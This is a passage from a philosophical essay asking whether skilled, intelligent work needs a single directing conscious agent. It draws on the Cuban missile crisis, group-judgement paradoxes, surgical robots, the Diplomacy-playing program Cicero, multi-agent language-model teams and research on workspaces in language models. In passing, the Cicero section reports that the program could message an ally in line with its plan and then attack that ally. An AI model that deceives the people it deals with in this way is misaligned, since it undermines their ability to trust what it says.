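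On average, the experts were about as accurate outside their own fields as inside them. This seems to support the generality claim, because it suggests that whatever skill they had carried over between fields. But the average combines two kinds of expert with opposite results. Tetlock called people who explain most things by one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about the study, foxes predicted better in their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs predicted worse. The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Perhaps a hedgehog who knows a lot about a country can find more reasons to think his big idea applies there.

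A way of thinking that people bring to any field does seem to affect political judgement, much as readiness to stop when something looks wrong helps both surgeons and radiologists. The foxes' results suggest that knowledge of the field also helps. But even the best foxes left most of the variation unexplained, so there was little expertise to transfer. A surgeon who cuts a vein finds out at once, while a political forecaster may wait years to learn whether she was wrong and can then argue that she was nearly right. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a later project, sponsored by American intelligence services, showed that it is possible to find good forecasters and train them.

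Tetlock's questions tested forecasting, but not the other skills a politician needs, such as winning votes, keeping allies and knowing when to give way. Gregory Treat, who hosts a podcast about elite families, argues that mastery of one field carries over well only to similar fields. His main example is technology executives who go into politics, do badly and withdraw. He thinks the instincts that made them successful mislead them in a field that depends so much on custom and people. In American law, for instance, growing wheat on your own farm can count as taking part in interstate commerce, which an engineer could not work out from reading the Constitution.

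This fits the evidence on surgeons, but Treat cites no study of politicians. He also says that experts hate becoming beginners again because they lose status. If so, some of the executives may have given up before they had time to learn, and their failure would be weak evidence of how well their skills transfer. Tetlock's hedgehogs complicate this further, because their instincts misled them most in the fields they knew best.

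### Three explanations of the same crisis

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy heard about them two days later and called together a group of advisers, known as the ExCom. On 22 October, he announced a naval blockade to stop military equipment from reaching the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

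The political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to compare three models of how governments act, most fully in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. He illustrates them with a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves, shown on a screen. One person might be moving the pieces according to a plan, as she would naturally assume, but it might also be that several organisations each move their own pieces by routine, or that several players bargain over every move.

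The rational actor model treats a government as one person who has a consistent set of goals, considers the options and picks the best. To explain an action, an analyst looks for a goal that the action would have served well, which is Dennett's test for agency applied to a country.

The blockade seems to fit this model. Doing nothing would have made American promises look worthless, and diplomacy would have given the Soviet Union time to finish the sites. Approaching Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion or an air strike would have killed Russians and might have led to an attack on Berlin. A blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It also left the next move to Khrushchev, and the United States was much stronger in the waters where he would have to make it.

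An explanation can be as persuasive as this one and still be wrong. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his officials hid the promise for years. Yet Allison's example of this kind of explanation gives good reasons why the United States would not trade those missiles for the Soviet ones in Cuba, including that the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions.

It also does not easily explain the missile sites. The Soviet Union carefully shipped the missiles in secret, but its troops then built the launch sites with little camouflage, in layouts that American analysts recognised from photographs of Soviet territory. Building so openly was foolish if Khrushchev wanted the missiles to stay hidden, and the secret shipping made no sense if he wanted the Americans to find them. An analyst can always call the building work a mistake, but that doesn't explain why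 it happened.

Allison's second model explains it better. It treats a government as a collection of large organisations, each with its own job and standard procedures. Leaders can decide which procedures to start, but they can do little to change them during a crisis. Allison compares this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play that the team has already practised. On this model, the Soviet troops built the sites as they had always built them at home, where they didn't need to hide them. Other organisations, with different habits, had arranged the secret shipping.

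The same model explains why the Americans found the missiles when they did. Officials decided on 4 October to send a plane over western Cuba, but the flight did not happen until ten days later because the Air Force and the CIA both wanted to make it. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes.

It also explains part of the decision to blockade Cuba. At first, Kennedy and most of the ExCom wanted a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its version also targeted airports, storage depots and artillery. The Air Force would promise no more than 90% success for a small strike. American manuals classified the missiles as "mobile", so the planners thought they needed to bomb a wide area. In the second week, officials learned that moving the missiles would take six days. By then, Kennedy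 had chosen the blockade, partly because a small strike had seemed impossible.

The Navy then ran the blockade according to its own plan. When Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, asked what it would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the head of the Navy waved a book of regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. Allison also suspected that the Navy had kept its ships farther from Cuba than Kennedy had ordered, but he admitted this was partly guesswork.

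In the third model, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials who have different jobs, reputations and ideas about what is right. The result may be one that nobody wanted. Allison writes that "action does not presuppose intention", which comes close to directly denying the direction claim.

According to this model, the missiles were a different problem for each official. Kennedy had staked his authority on a public assurance that there were no such weapons in Cuba, and took their arrival as a personal betrayal. The military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro. McNamara at first thought the missiles made little difference, because the Soviet Union could already hit the United States from its own territory. When he realised Kennedy would insist on a strong response, he argued for a blockade as the safest one. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, thought a surprise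 attack would be another Pearl Harbor.

The president was away campaigning on the first Wednesday, and when he got back, the advisers he trusted most had united behind the blockade. The supporters of an air strike included people he found harder to work with. Allison thinks a slightly different combination of people and events might have produced an air strike instead.

### What the Soviet documents add

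Allison had much better sources on Washington than on Moscow, so he could say little about bargaining among Soviet officials. Documents from the Russian defence ministry's archive, published in the early 2020s, have filled some of this gap. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok described them in 2023.

They suggest that habit alone does not explain the exposed missile sites. Khrushchev came up with the plan for Cuba himself, and a small group of officers prepared it in great secrecy. The head of the Soviet missile forces visited the island briefly and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who arrived later found that the trees were too far apart. A Soviet general already working in Cuba had doubted that anyone could hide missiles there from American planes, but his superiors did not welcome the warning.

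This combines Allison's second and third models. The troops lacked a good procedure for hiding missiles in Cuba, and the officials who reported to Khrushchev had reasons to tell him his plan would work. It also gives more support to the direction claim than either model does, because one man set the goal. He later dropped it and withdrew the missiles, but he had very little control over the steps in between. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow while Khrushchev was trying to end the crisis.

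### How much Kennedy controlled

Critics soon objected that Allison had made the president look too weak. In a 1972 article, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that presidents choose their senior officials, who therefore tend to share their values, and that presidents can get what they want from the bureaucracy when they pay attention to an issue.

Bendor and Hammond (1992) develop this criticism in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They ask why a president would need to bargain with people he can dismiss. He may have to if they have powerful friends in Congress, or if they know things that he doesn't. But Bendor and Hammond find little bargaining in Allison's account of the ExCom. People who argue about whether to bomb Cuba may share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, in which case they will try to persuade one another before they make deals. If the blockade had been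 a compromise that nobody wanted, one would also expect evidence that Kennedy preferred something else when he chose it. Bendor and Hammond find none, and quote Robert Kennedy's remark that the decision was "up to one single man".

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the recordings mostly support the critics. On 27 October, several of his advisers opposed a trade involving the missiles in Turkey, but he kept returning to the idea and eventually made the secret promise. This is strong support for the direction claim, because he held on to a goal despite their opposition and changed the plan to fit it.

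But a president can choose only from the options he knows about. On 21 October Kennedy asked the Air Force again about a small strike, and its commander repeated the figure of 90%. Bendor and Hammond observe that subordinates with better information have the most influence when the president doesn't realise what he is missing. Even if nobody deceived Kennedy, a label in a manual was enough to remove an option he wanted, and he had no reason to ask about the label. He directed the choice between a strike and a blockade, but not the work that determined what each would involve.

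Some of the intelligence came from the organisations, which did more than get in the way of a conscious president. Bendor and Hammond think that Allison missed this because he compared real organisations with a perfectly rational person. They point out that the United States could not have photographed the missiles or run a blockade without routines. Organisations can also be more reliable than their parts. When the Navy was developing the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of finishing on time, at least one will do so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three teams that each have an even chance, this is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

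Simple routines can also produce complex behaviour. Bendor and Hammond give the example of a rule that multiplies a number *x* by 1 − *x* and then by 3.7, and repeats this with the result. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and so on, which looks random. Complicated behaviour is not necessarily skilled, so a strategy called tit for tat is a better example for the question of direction. It is used in games where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The result is lasting cooperation with a friendly opponent, retaliation against a hostile one and forgiveness for one who starts cooperating. The strategy's moves depend on what happened earlier in the game, though no part of the rule represents a goal.

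Even so, tit for tat could not have come up with a trade as an alternative to a strike or a blockade. People had to think of new options during the crisis, and Kennedy's attention mattered most when no existing routine fitted. As with surgeons, this better supports the view that a conscious mind is involved at difficult points in the work than the view that it directs all of it.

It is also possible that no single model fits everything. Bernstein's review of the book's 1999 edition, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the book neither explains the crisis nor solves all the conceptual problems of the original. Still, the three models help show that the ten-day delay and the building of the missile sites count against a single director, while the secret promise about Turkey counts in favour of one.

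### When the majority contradicts itself

Kennedy could make the American position consistent by making the final decision himself. Many groups, such as courts and committees, have no one with that power. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a group can still be an agent, with its own beliefs and goals, if it is organised in the right way.

They start from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three officials have to decide whether to bomb some missile sites. They all agree that they should do it if, and only if, the missiles have to go *and* an air strike would destroy them all. They vote as follows:

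| | Do the missiles have to go? | Would a strike destroy them all? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent. B doubts that a strike would work, and C thinks, as McNamara did at first, that the missiles make little difference. But majorities believe that the missiles have to go, that a strike would destroy them, and that these are the only conditions for a strike, yet a majority votes against one. Anyone who treated these majorities as one person would have to call that person irrational.

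A different voting rule will not necessarily help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's judgements on linked questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works whatever the members think, provided that each of them is consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' answers to that question.
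- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers for the group.

A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. It has good reason to want consistency, because the officials cannot both bomb the sites and leave them alone. Korsgaard makes a similar point about a person with one body. Other people also need to rely on what the group says. An ally who hears on Monday that the missiles have to go and that a strike would work will not know what to expect if the group votes against a strike on Tuesday.

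One solution is to let a single official decide everything, which gives up equal weight. Kennedy did roughly this, as one would expect if the unity claim were true. But a group can also give up the third condition. It might vote only on the first two questions and derive the last answer from the results. The three officials would then order a strike, although two of them are against it. Or the group might take the questions in order and refuse to let a later answer contradict earlier ones. A clerk or a simple computer program could apply either rule without having any opinion about missiles.

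The group can even make a decision that every member rejects. Suppose the officials add a third condition, that the Soviet Union would not retaliate. A rejects only the third condition, B only the second, and C only the first. All three officials therefore oppose a strike. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes only on the conditions will order the strike.

This is a strong argument against the claim that intentions must come from one conscious source. A procedure would give the group a unified position, with a goal, beliefs that support an action and a commitment to carry it out, even though nobody in the room would have decided that a strike was right.

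In practice, three officials who all opposed a strike would probably reconsider. List and Pettit describe a procedure that allows for this, in which members discuss which answers to change when a new vote conflicts with what the group has already accepted. That seems wiser than starting a war because a rule requires it, but somebody has to notice that the rule has produced an absurd result. A defender of the argument can say that the procedure works only because conscious people are watching it, and that they also had to choose it, understand the questions and carry out the decision. This is true of real committees, but different people can notice the conflict each time, and none of them has to be in charge of the others, so the reply supports the need for conscious members but not for a single conscious agent.

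### Whether a government could be conscious

A defender of the consciousness claim might accept that a government can be a single agent and argue that the government itself is conscious. This would preserve the argument for a directing mind, with the whole group as the conscious agent.

In a 2018 paper, List tentatively argues that group agents such as courts and states have no phenomenal consciousness. His argument depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers dispute. The neurons in one official's brain are far more tightly connected than the officials around a table, so on this theory each official is conscious and the committee is not.

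The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the idea is harder to dismiss. His 2015 paper, *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses people who believe that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised. Most of them think that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of an intelligent alien with a very different body. Schwitzgebel imagines one alien that thinks with detachable limbs, which keep exchanging signals when separated, and another whose head contains millions of insects instead of neurons. If these aliens talked, pursued goals and protected themselves, it would seem prejudiced to deny that they were conscious just because their parts were separate or were themselves living things.

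He then points out that the United States has much in common with them. Its parts exchange enormous amounts of information. It monitors its borders, responds to threats and makes statements about itself, as it did when Kennedy announced the blockade on television. Schwitzgebel does not conclude that the country is conscious, but he thinks materialists should either take the possibility seriously or explain what the country lacks that a rabbit has.

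One answer is that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts, a rule that is also found in integrated information theory. Schwitzgebel objects that this rule seems arbitrary. In a thought experiment of Ned Block's, tiny conscious creatures gradually take over the work of the particles in a person's body, and she goes on behaving exactly as before. According to the rule, she would have stopped being conscious, although neither she nor anyone else could tell.

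Another answer is that the United States is much less like a single creature than the aliens are, which Allison's second and third models support. An alien whose limbs spent ten days arguing about which of them should look at a threat would seem less like one mind than Schwitzgebel's examples do. But people are not perfectly unified either, as the split-brain patients and the patients who failed their errands show, and nobody concludes that they are unconscious. It is hard to say how much unity would be enough for consciousness.

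Even if the United States were conscious, its consciousness might not have directed anything. Kennedy, his advisers, the Navy and their procedures already explain the blockade, and adding an experience belonging to the whole country would not explain any step better. The blockade would support the claim that intelligent action requires a unifying conscious agent only if that experience had helped produce it.

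The officials' conscious thoughts and feelings plausibly affected what the government did. McNamara thought about nuclear war, Robert Kennedy thought about Pearl Harbor, and the president was angry with Khrushchev. As with the crew of the *Palau*, nobody can remove these people to see whether the procedures would have worked without anyone conscious. The crisis and the voting paradox therefore count against the need for one conscious agent that unifies the work, but they leave open whether the work needs conscious agents at all. A negotiation in which some of the parties are machines, such as the programs that play the board game Diplomacy, would be a better test of that.

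## Machines that operate and negotiate

Machines come closer than a ship's crew or a government to testing whether procedures work without conscious people, since nobody can remove the people from a crew or a government to find out. Some machines now do parts of a surgeon's or a negotiator's job, and the engineers who built them know, at least in outline, which components instruct which others.

### Robots without a central controller

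Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple mechanisms that turned sensor readings into movement. Most robots at the time used their sensors to build a model of the world, worked out a plan inside the model and then carried it out. Brooks's robots had neither a model nor a planner. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes one called Allen. Its lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the third sent it to explore distant places. Each higher layer operated only when the one below it was idle.

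When the robot Allen steered round a chair, its route came from its layers blocking and overriding one another's signals. Nothing inside Allen had planned the route, though somebody watching might say that it was trying to reach the far side of the room. Another of the robots, Toto, built a map as it wandered, although its design had no central store of data.

Brooks advertised this as intelligence without representation, but Müller thinks his robots differed from conventional machines in having no central controller. He argues that conventional machines have no more representations of their own than Brooks's robots did, because a number in a program stands for a location only to the programmer who reads it that way.

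Müller sees no argument that a machine would need central control for any of the basic abilities listed by the philosopher Robert Kirk, which include keeping information about its surroundings, interpreting it and choosing between courses of action in light of its goals. He makes an exception for conscious experience, because he thinks the sort of agency people express when they say "I am the one" who perceives and decides does require a central agent. So a conscious machine would need central control, but he knows of no argument that an intelligent machine would have to be conscious.

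Müller's claim about conscious machines is the weaker half of this verdict. He admits that it is a tautology, since he has already described a conscious agent as a central one. Split-brain patients also say "I", although the hemisphere that says it did not choose the shovel. Müller also holds that human experience is one of the causes of human action, so he does not think consciousness is useless.

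Brooks's robots were also far from capable of surgery. According to a standard textbook that Müller cites, they failed at tasks that required combining sensor readings over time, and they were hard to switch to a new task. A defender of the direction claim could have predicted both problems, since a director is supposed to keep track of the work and allow for a change of goal. According to the same textbook, engineers rarely build commercial robots the way Brooks did, and usually put something else on top of a reactive layer.

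### A robot that clips and cuts

SRT-H is a system for autonomous surgery whose top layer is a neural network that gives instructions in words. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it on the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal, using pig organs outside the body. The robot grips the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube (usually the cystic duct) and cuts it, then does the same to the other (usually the cystic artery). *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this stage into 17 tasks, including the moves back to a starting position after each clip or cut.

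A news article, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, and the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), explain how the two networks work together:

1. Every three seconds, the upper network receives the five latest pictures from the camera that shows the operation. It names the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also signals whether the robot needs to correct something and, if so, gives a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".
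3. The lower network receives either the task or the correction, depending on the signal.
4. It combines that instruction with pictures from the cameras and produces roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Both networks learned by imitation. People operated the robot by hand to produce about 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operators deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

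SRT-H then completed all 17 tasks on eight new gallbladders without anyone correcting it. In one recording, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the upper network redirects it to one. Recovery matters because a robot that got each task right 95% of the time and could not recover from errors would finish all 17 only about 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷). Eight successes are still a small sample, since a system that worked 70% of the time would succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

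This is good evidence for part of the direction claim. The upper network chooses the next step and another component follows its instructions, and according to the project page, this hierarchy made the robot better at recovering from mistakes. But the upper network's abilities are very limited. It works from a few recent images, so it probably infers how far the operation has progressed from which clips are in place. It chose the right next task 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. Like Minsky's Builder, it directs the work without understanding its purpose, so it does not start a homunculus regress.

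People also did much of the difficult thinking beforehand. For the training data, they cleared the tissue until both tubes were in plain view, and discarded about a tenth of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal. Surgeons mostly injure the bile duct because they misread the anatomy, so SRT-H learned a stage that comes after the most dangerous judgement. During the tests, people also reloaded the clips and changed the tools. The movements were fairly easy even by the standards of robotic surgery, and *SutureBot* (2025), a paper on robotic stitching, notes that they take less dexterity than suturing.

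More recently, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a two-armed robot to remove a rabbit's appendix and tested it on living animals. The network that moves the arms takes in only the last fifth of a second, which isn't enough to show how far the operation has progressed, so it needs a label for the current phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. A second network was meant to supply the label from the video, but in the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon chose the phase by pressing a key.

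With this help, the robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped one arm before the network had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. In simulations, the robot lifted the tissue, reached the site and closed its jaws in 81% of attempts when given the correct phase label, but in only 25% when the labels came from a network trained on video of the demonstrations.

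The robot's problem resembles that of the patients who had the skills for their errands but did not use them at the right time. As the direction claim says, something has to keep track of how far the work has progressed. Here, though, it only had to supply one of four labels in a fixed order. A conscious surgeon supplied the label in the rabbit operations, while in the most successful simulations the software read the phase from the state of the simulated operation.

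### Cicero's intents

Diplomacy is a board game about a war in Europe. Seven players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at the same moment, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta published a program called Cicero that played it against people. It had a planner, which chose the moves, and a language model, which wrote the messages. Each round of negotiation went roughly as follows:

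1. Cicero predicted what every player would probably do, given the board, the conversation so far and how people had played in similar positions.
2. The planner looked for better moves. It scored each player's options by their expected result minus λ times their distance from human play. If λ is zero, the planner assumes that everyone simply plays for the best result. If λ is large, it assumes they play much as people usually do.
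3. The planner passed an "intent" to the language model. This consisted of the moves Cicero meant to make and a plausible set of moves for the player it was writing to.
4. The language model wrote messages to fit the intent, and filters removed those that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or would have harmed Cicero's position.
5. When a reply arrived, the process started again, and the plan could change.

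Cicero played 40 games in an online league with 82 people. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero, a program that only played a game, came as close as any described so far to having a central source of intent. But its intents fall short of intentions in Bratman's sense, which a person keeps to unless something makes her reconsider. Cicero recomputed its intents whenever a message came in, and they covered only the current turn. It could send an ally a message that matched its plan, then attack that ally because the plan had changed. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that it did not model how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game. Cicero could play well for a whole game without any part of it holding a plan for the whole game, although its estimates of a position's value looked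 beyond the current turn.

An analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, so negotiation may not explain its success.

Duffy and colleagues did without the separate planner and had general-purpose language models, with no training in Diplomacy, write both the messages and the orders. The surrounding software helped the model considerably by describing the board in words, listing the legal moves and the nearest enemies, and keeping a record of alliances and a private diary. So part of the model's memory of its plan was in a text file, which it reread before each move.

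Each model played France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, but the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid. Models can therefore play a full game without a separate planner. The experiment can't show whether they need one to play as well as Cicero, because Cicero faced human opponents.

Combining the two jobs in one model may also hurt its performance. The two strongest models, o3 and Kimi-K2, scored about the same when they could negotiate, but o3 did clearly better without negotiation. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations had made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies.

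General-purpose models can also keep working for much longer than a surgical robot does. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its test tasks, mostly software work, could not reliably measure anything longer. We can learn little from this estimate about how the model keeps a task on course, but it makes it hard to maintain that machines can manage only short, rehearsed sequences.

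### Teams with and without a coordinator

Engineers can test the direction claim more directly by giving the same task to one language model, a team with a coordinator and a team of equals. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for nine models and six kinds of task. In a coordinated team, one model divides up the work, checks the results and combines them. In a team of equals, the models exchange messages until they agree. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single model. The table gives average success rates for five of the tasks.

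| Task | One model | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Teams with a coordinator did not clearly beat teams of equals, as they should have if skilled work needed a director above the workers. They did slightly better on financial analysis and software, and slightly worse on the other tasks. The choice between one model and several mattered far more, and the better choice depended on the task.

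An analyst's question about a company is easy to divide, since one model can read the official filings while another follows the news. The Minecraft task was to make an object from materials, and each step depended on the one before. In one example, a single model looked up a recipe, moved the stone into place and made a wall in three turns. In a coordinated team, only one of the three members did necessary work. The other two were assigned to research the recipe and to check the materials, which everybody could already see.

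These results offer the unity claim some unexpected support. Skilled workflows are sequential, and on the most sequential task one model did much better than any team. Kim, Gu and colleagues think this is because a single model has the whole history of the work available, while a team has to compress that history into messages. This explanation supports keeping information together, but it isn't evidence that the work needs a director or consciousness. The fixed budget also exaggerates the difference, because every message left a team with less capacity for the task.

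A coordinator may be more useful for catching errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination. Relative to 1 for a single model, the estimate was 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, 7.8 for teams of equals and 17.2 for teams whose members never communicated. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single models, and the estimate did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination.

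Later studies disagree about hierarchy. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that teams on missions such as scouting, transport and rescue generally progressed faster with a hierarchy designed for the mission. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 runs with teams of 4 to 256 models, found that teams did best when the researchers fixed only the order of turns and let the models choose their own roles. Hierarchies then sometimes formed on their own. The findings may be compatible, because a hierarchy that suits the task can help whether a designer or the team creates it.

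The sailors on the *Palau* also worked within a fixed structure and divided up the rest as they went. They recorded everyone's results on a shared chart, and teams of models seem to need something similar. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), models that see only their own part of a task can produce conflicting or duplicated work. Its remedy is to put the plan in a shared diagram of the tasks and how they depend on one another. The models draw up the diagram together, claim tasks from it and revise it as they learn more, with no single model in charge of it.

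### General intelligence as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler took this idea much further in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that a collection of AI services could do everything people can do, without being a single agent that pursues its own goals. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a component. The collection would be general because one of its services would be to develop new ones. Somebody could still use it to build an agent, as one of many products.

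If Drexler is right, the second step of the argument for a directing mind does not follow from the first. An intelligence could be general, meaning able to take on any field, without having a central source of intent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that many complex tasks do not divide easily into separate parts. In gallbladder surgery, for example, one service can identify the duct and another can place the clips if the anatomy is normal. But if the anatomy is odd, the way the tissue moves under the clip applier may be the first sign that the duct was misidentified. Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the report, found it plausible that services would come first, but was less confident that they would remain competitive with an integrated agent. The economist Robin Hanson treated the disagreement as a question of how "lumpy" AI services will be, meaning how much each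 one has to do by itself. He pointed out that human economies also divide complex work among many specialists and firms, and doubted that AI would be so lumpy that one system did nearly everything.

The experiments with teams support Drexler on financial analysis, which can be split among agents, but count against him on planning in Minecraft. The development of language models since 2019 is also mixed evidence. The same model can now write software, answer medical questions and play Diplomacy, which puts more abilities in one system than a separate service for each would. But people mostly use such a model as a service, giving it tasks that end. Combining many skills in one model therefore doesn't by itself produce a single lasting goal, so the generality claim can be true of a machine when the direction claim is not.

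### Where the goals come from

A defender of the argument can point out that people supplied the goals in all these cases. Brooks adjusted his robots until they behaved as he wanted. SRT-H imitated people who were trying to clip a duct, and Meta's researchers decided that Cicero should try to win.

Duffy and colleagues found that even the general-purpose models often left their armies where they were. Mistral-Small, a small model, did this in 59% of its orders. The figure fell to 24% when the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attack, telling the model that its units were conquistadors. With the same instructions, another small model won nine games out of ten instead of three. The models could already move an army, but people supplied the determination to do so by rewording the instructions.

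This is the weaker requirement again, that a conscious mind was involved somewhere in the history of the task. The machines meet it, as the executor of a will does, but they also set some intermediate goals themselves. For example, people chose Cicero's final goal, but nobody at Meta decided that it should attack Austria in a particular game. Its planner selected which players to attack and which to ally with.

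A system can also have direction even if its final goals came from outside. A cook wants dinner partly because evolution made her hungry, and although evolution had no conscious purpose on the usual scientific view, her goal still directs her work. Machines depend on people for their goals, but the direction claim is about what keeps the work on course once the goals are set.

### The dispute over machine consciousness

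If the machines are conscious, their success is no evidence that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. Few people would think that Allen or SRT-H is conscious, but there is more disagreement about language models.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on the way a living body regulates itself and stays alive, so a computer would not become conscious merely by running the right program. On this view, a language model could negotiate very well without being conscious. Seth also warns that people are too ready to see a mind in anything that talks.

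Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a different approach in a paper the same year, assuming for the sake of argument that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, and looked for them in AI systems. A system with more of these features is a better candidate, though no feature is proof. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini had gone further in 2024, arguing that if global workspace theory is true, language models equipped with memory and planning might already be conscious, or could become so with small changes.

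In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported evidence of such a workspace in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a large pattern of numbers called activations. The researchers used a tool they call the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how an activation affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts, and so shows which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

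Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of layers in the middle of the model. MindBlog reports that the J-space has all five properties the researchers looked for, and that they see it as similar in function to the brain's workspace.

The claim is only about function. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the idea through brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. This is access consciousness in Block's sense. A model could have all of it and still might have no subjective experience.

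The evidence also comes from Anthropic, the company whose product is in question. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the work. The two had several exchanges with one of the researchers in late May and early June 2026, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Most company research receives less scrutiny before publication, but this review does not replace replication by another laboratory.

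How much the finding matters depends on one's theory of consciousness. Dehaene has long held that a machine with the right kind of workspace would be conscious, so for him the important question is how closely the J-space resembles the brain's workspace. For Seth, the resemblance would not be enough, because the model is not alive. Integrated information theory implies that consciousness depends on the computer's physical structure and not on its program, so a workspace in the program would be irrelevant.

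The finding makes language models a poor counterexample to the modest form of the consciousness claim, which says that a new series of steps requires access. A model with a workspace may have access. The finding gives less support to Müller's link between consciousness and central control, since a workspace passes information around without controlling anything. To use these models as evidence that skilled work can proceed without *experience*, someone would first have to establish that they have none, which no accepted test can do.
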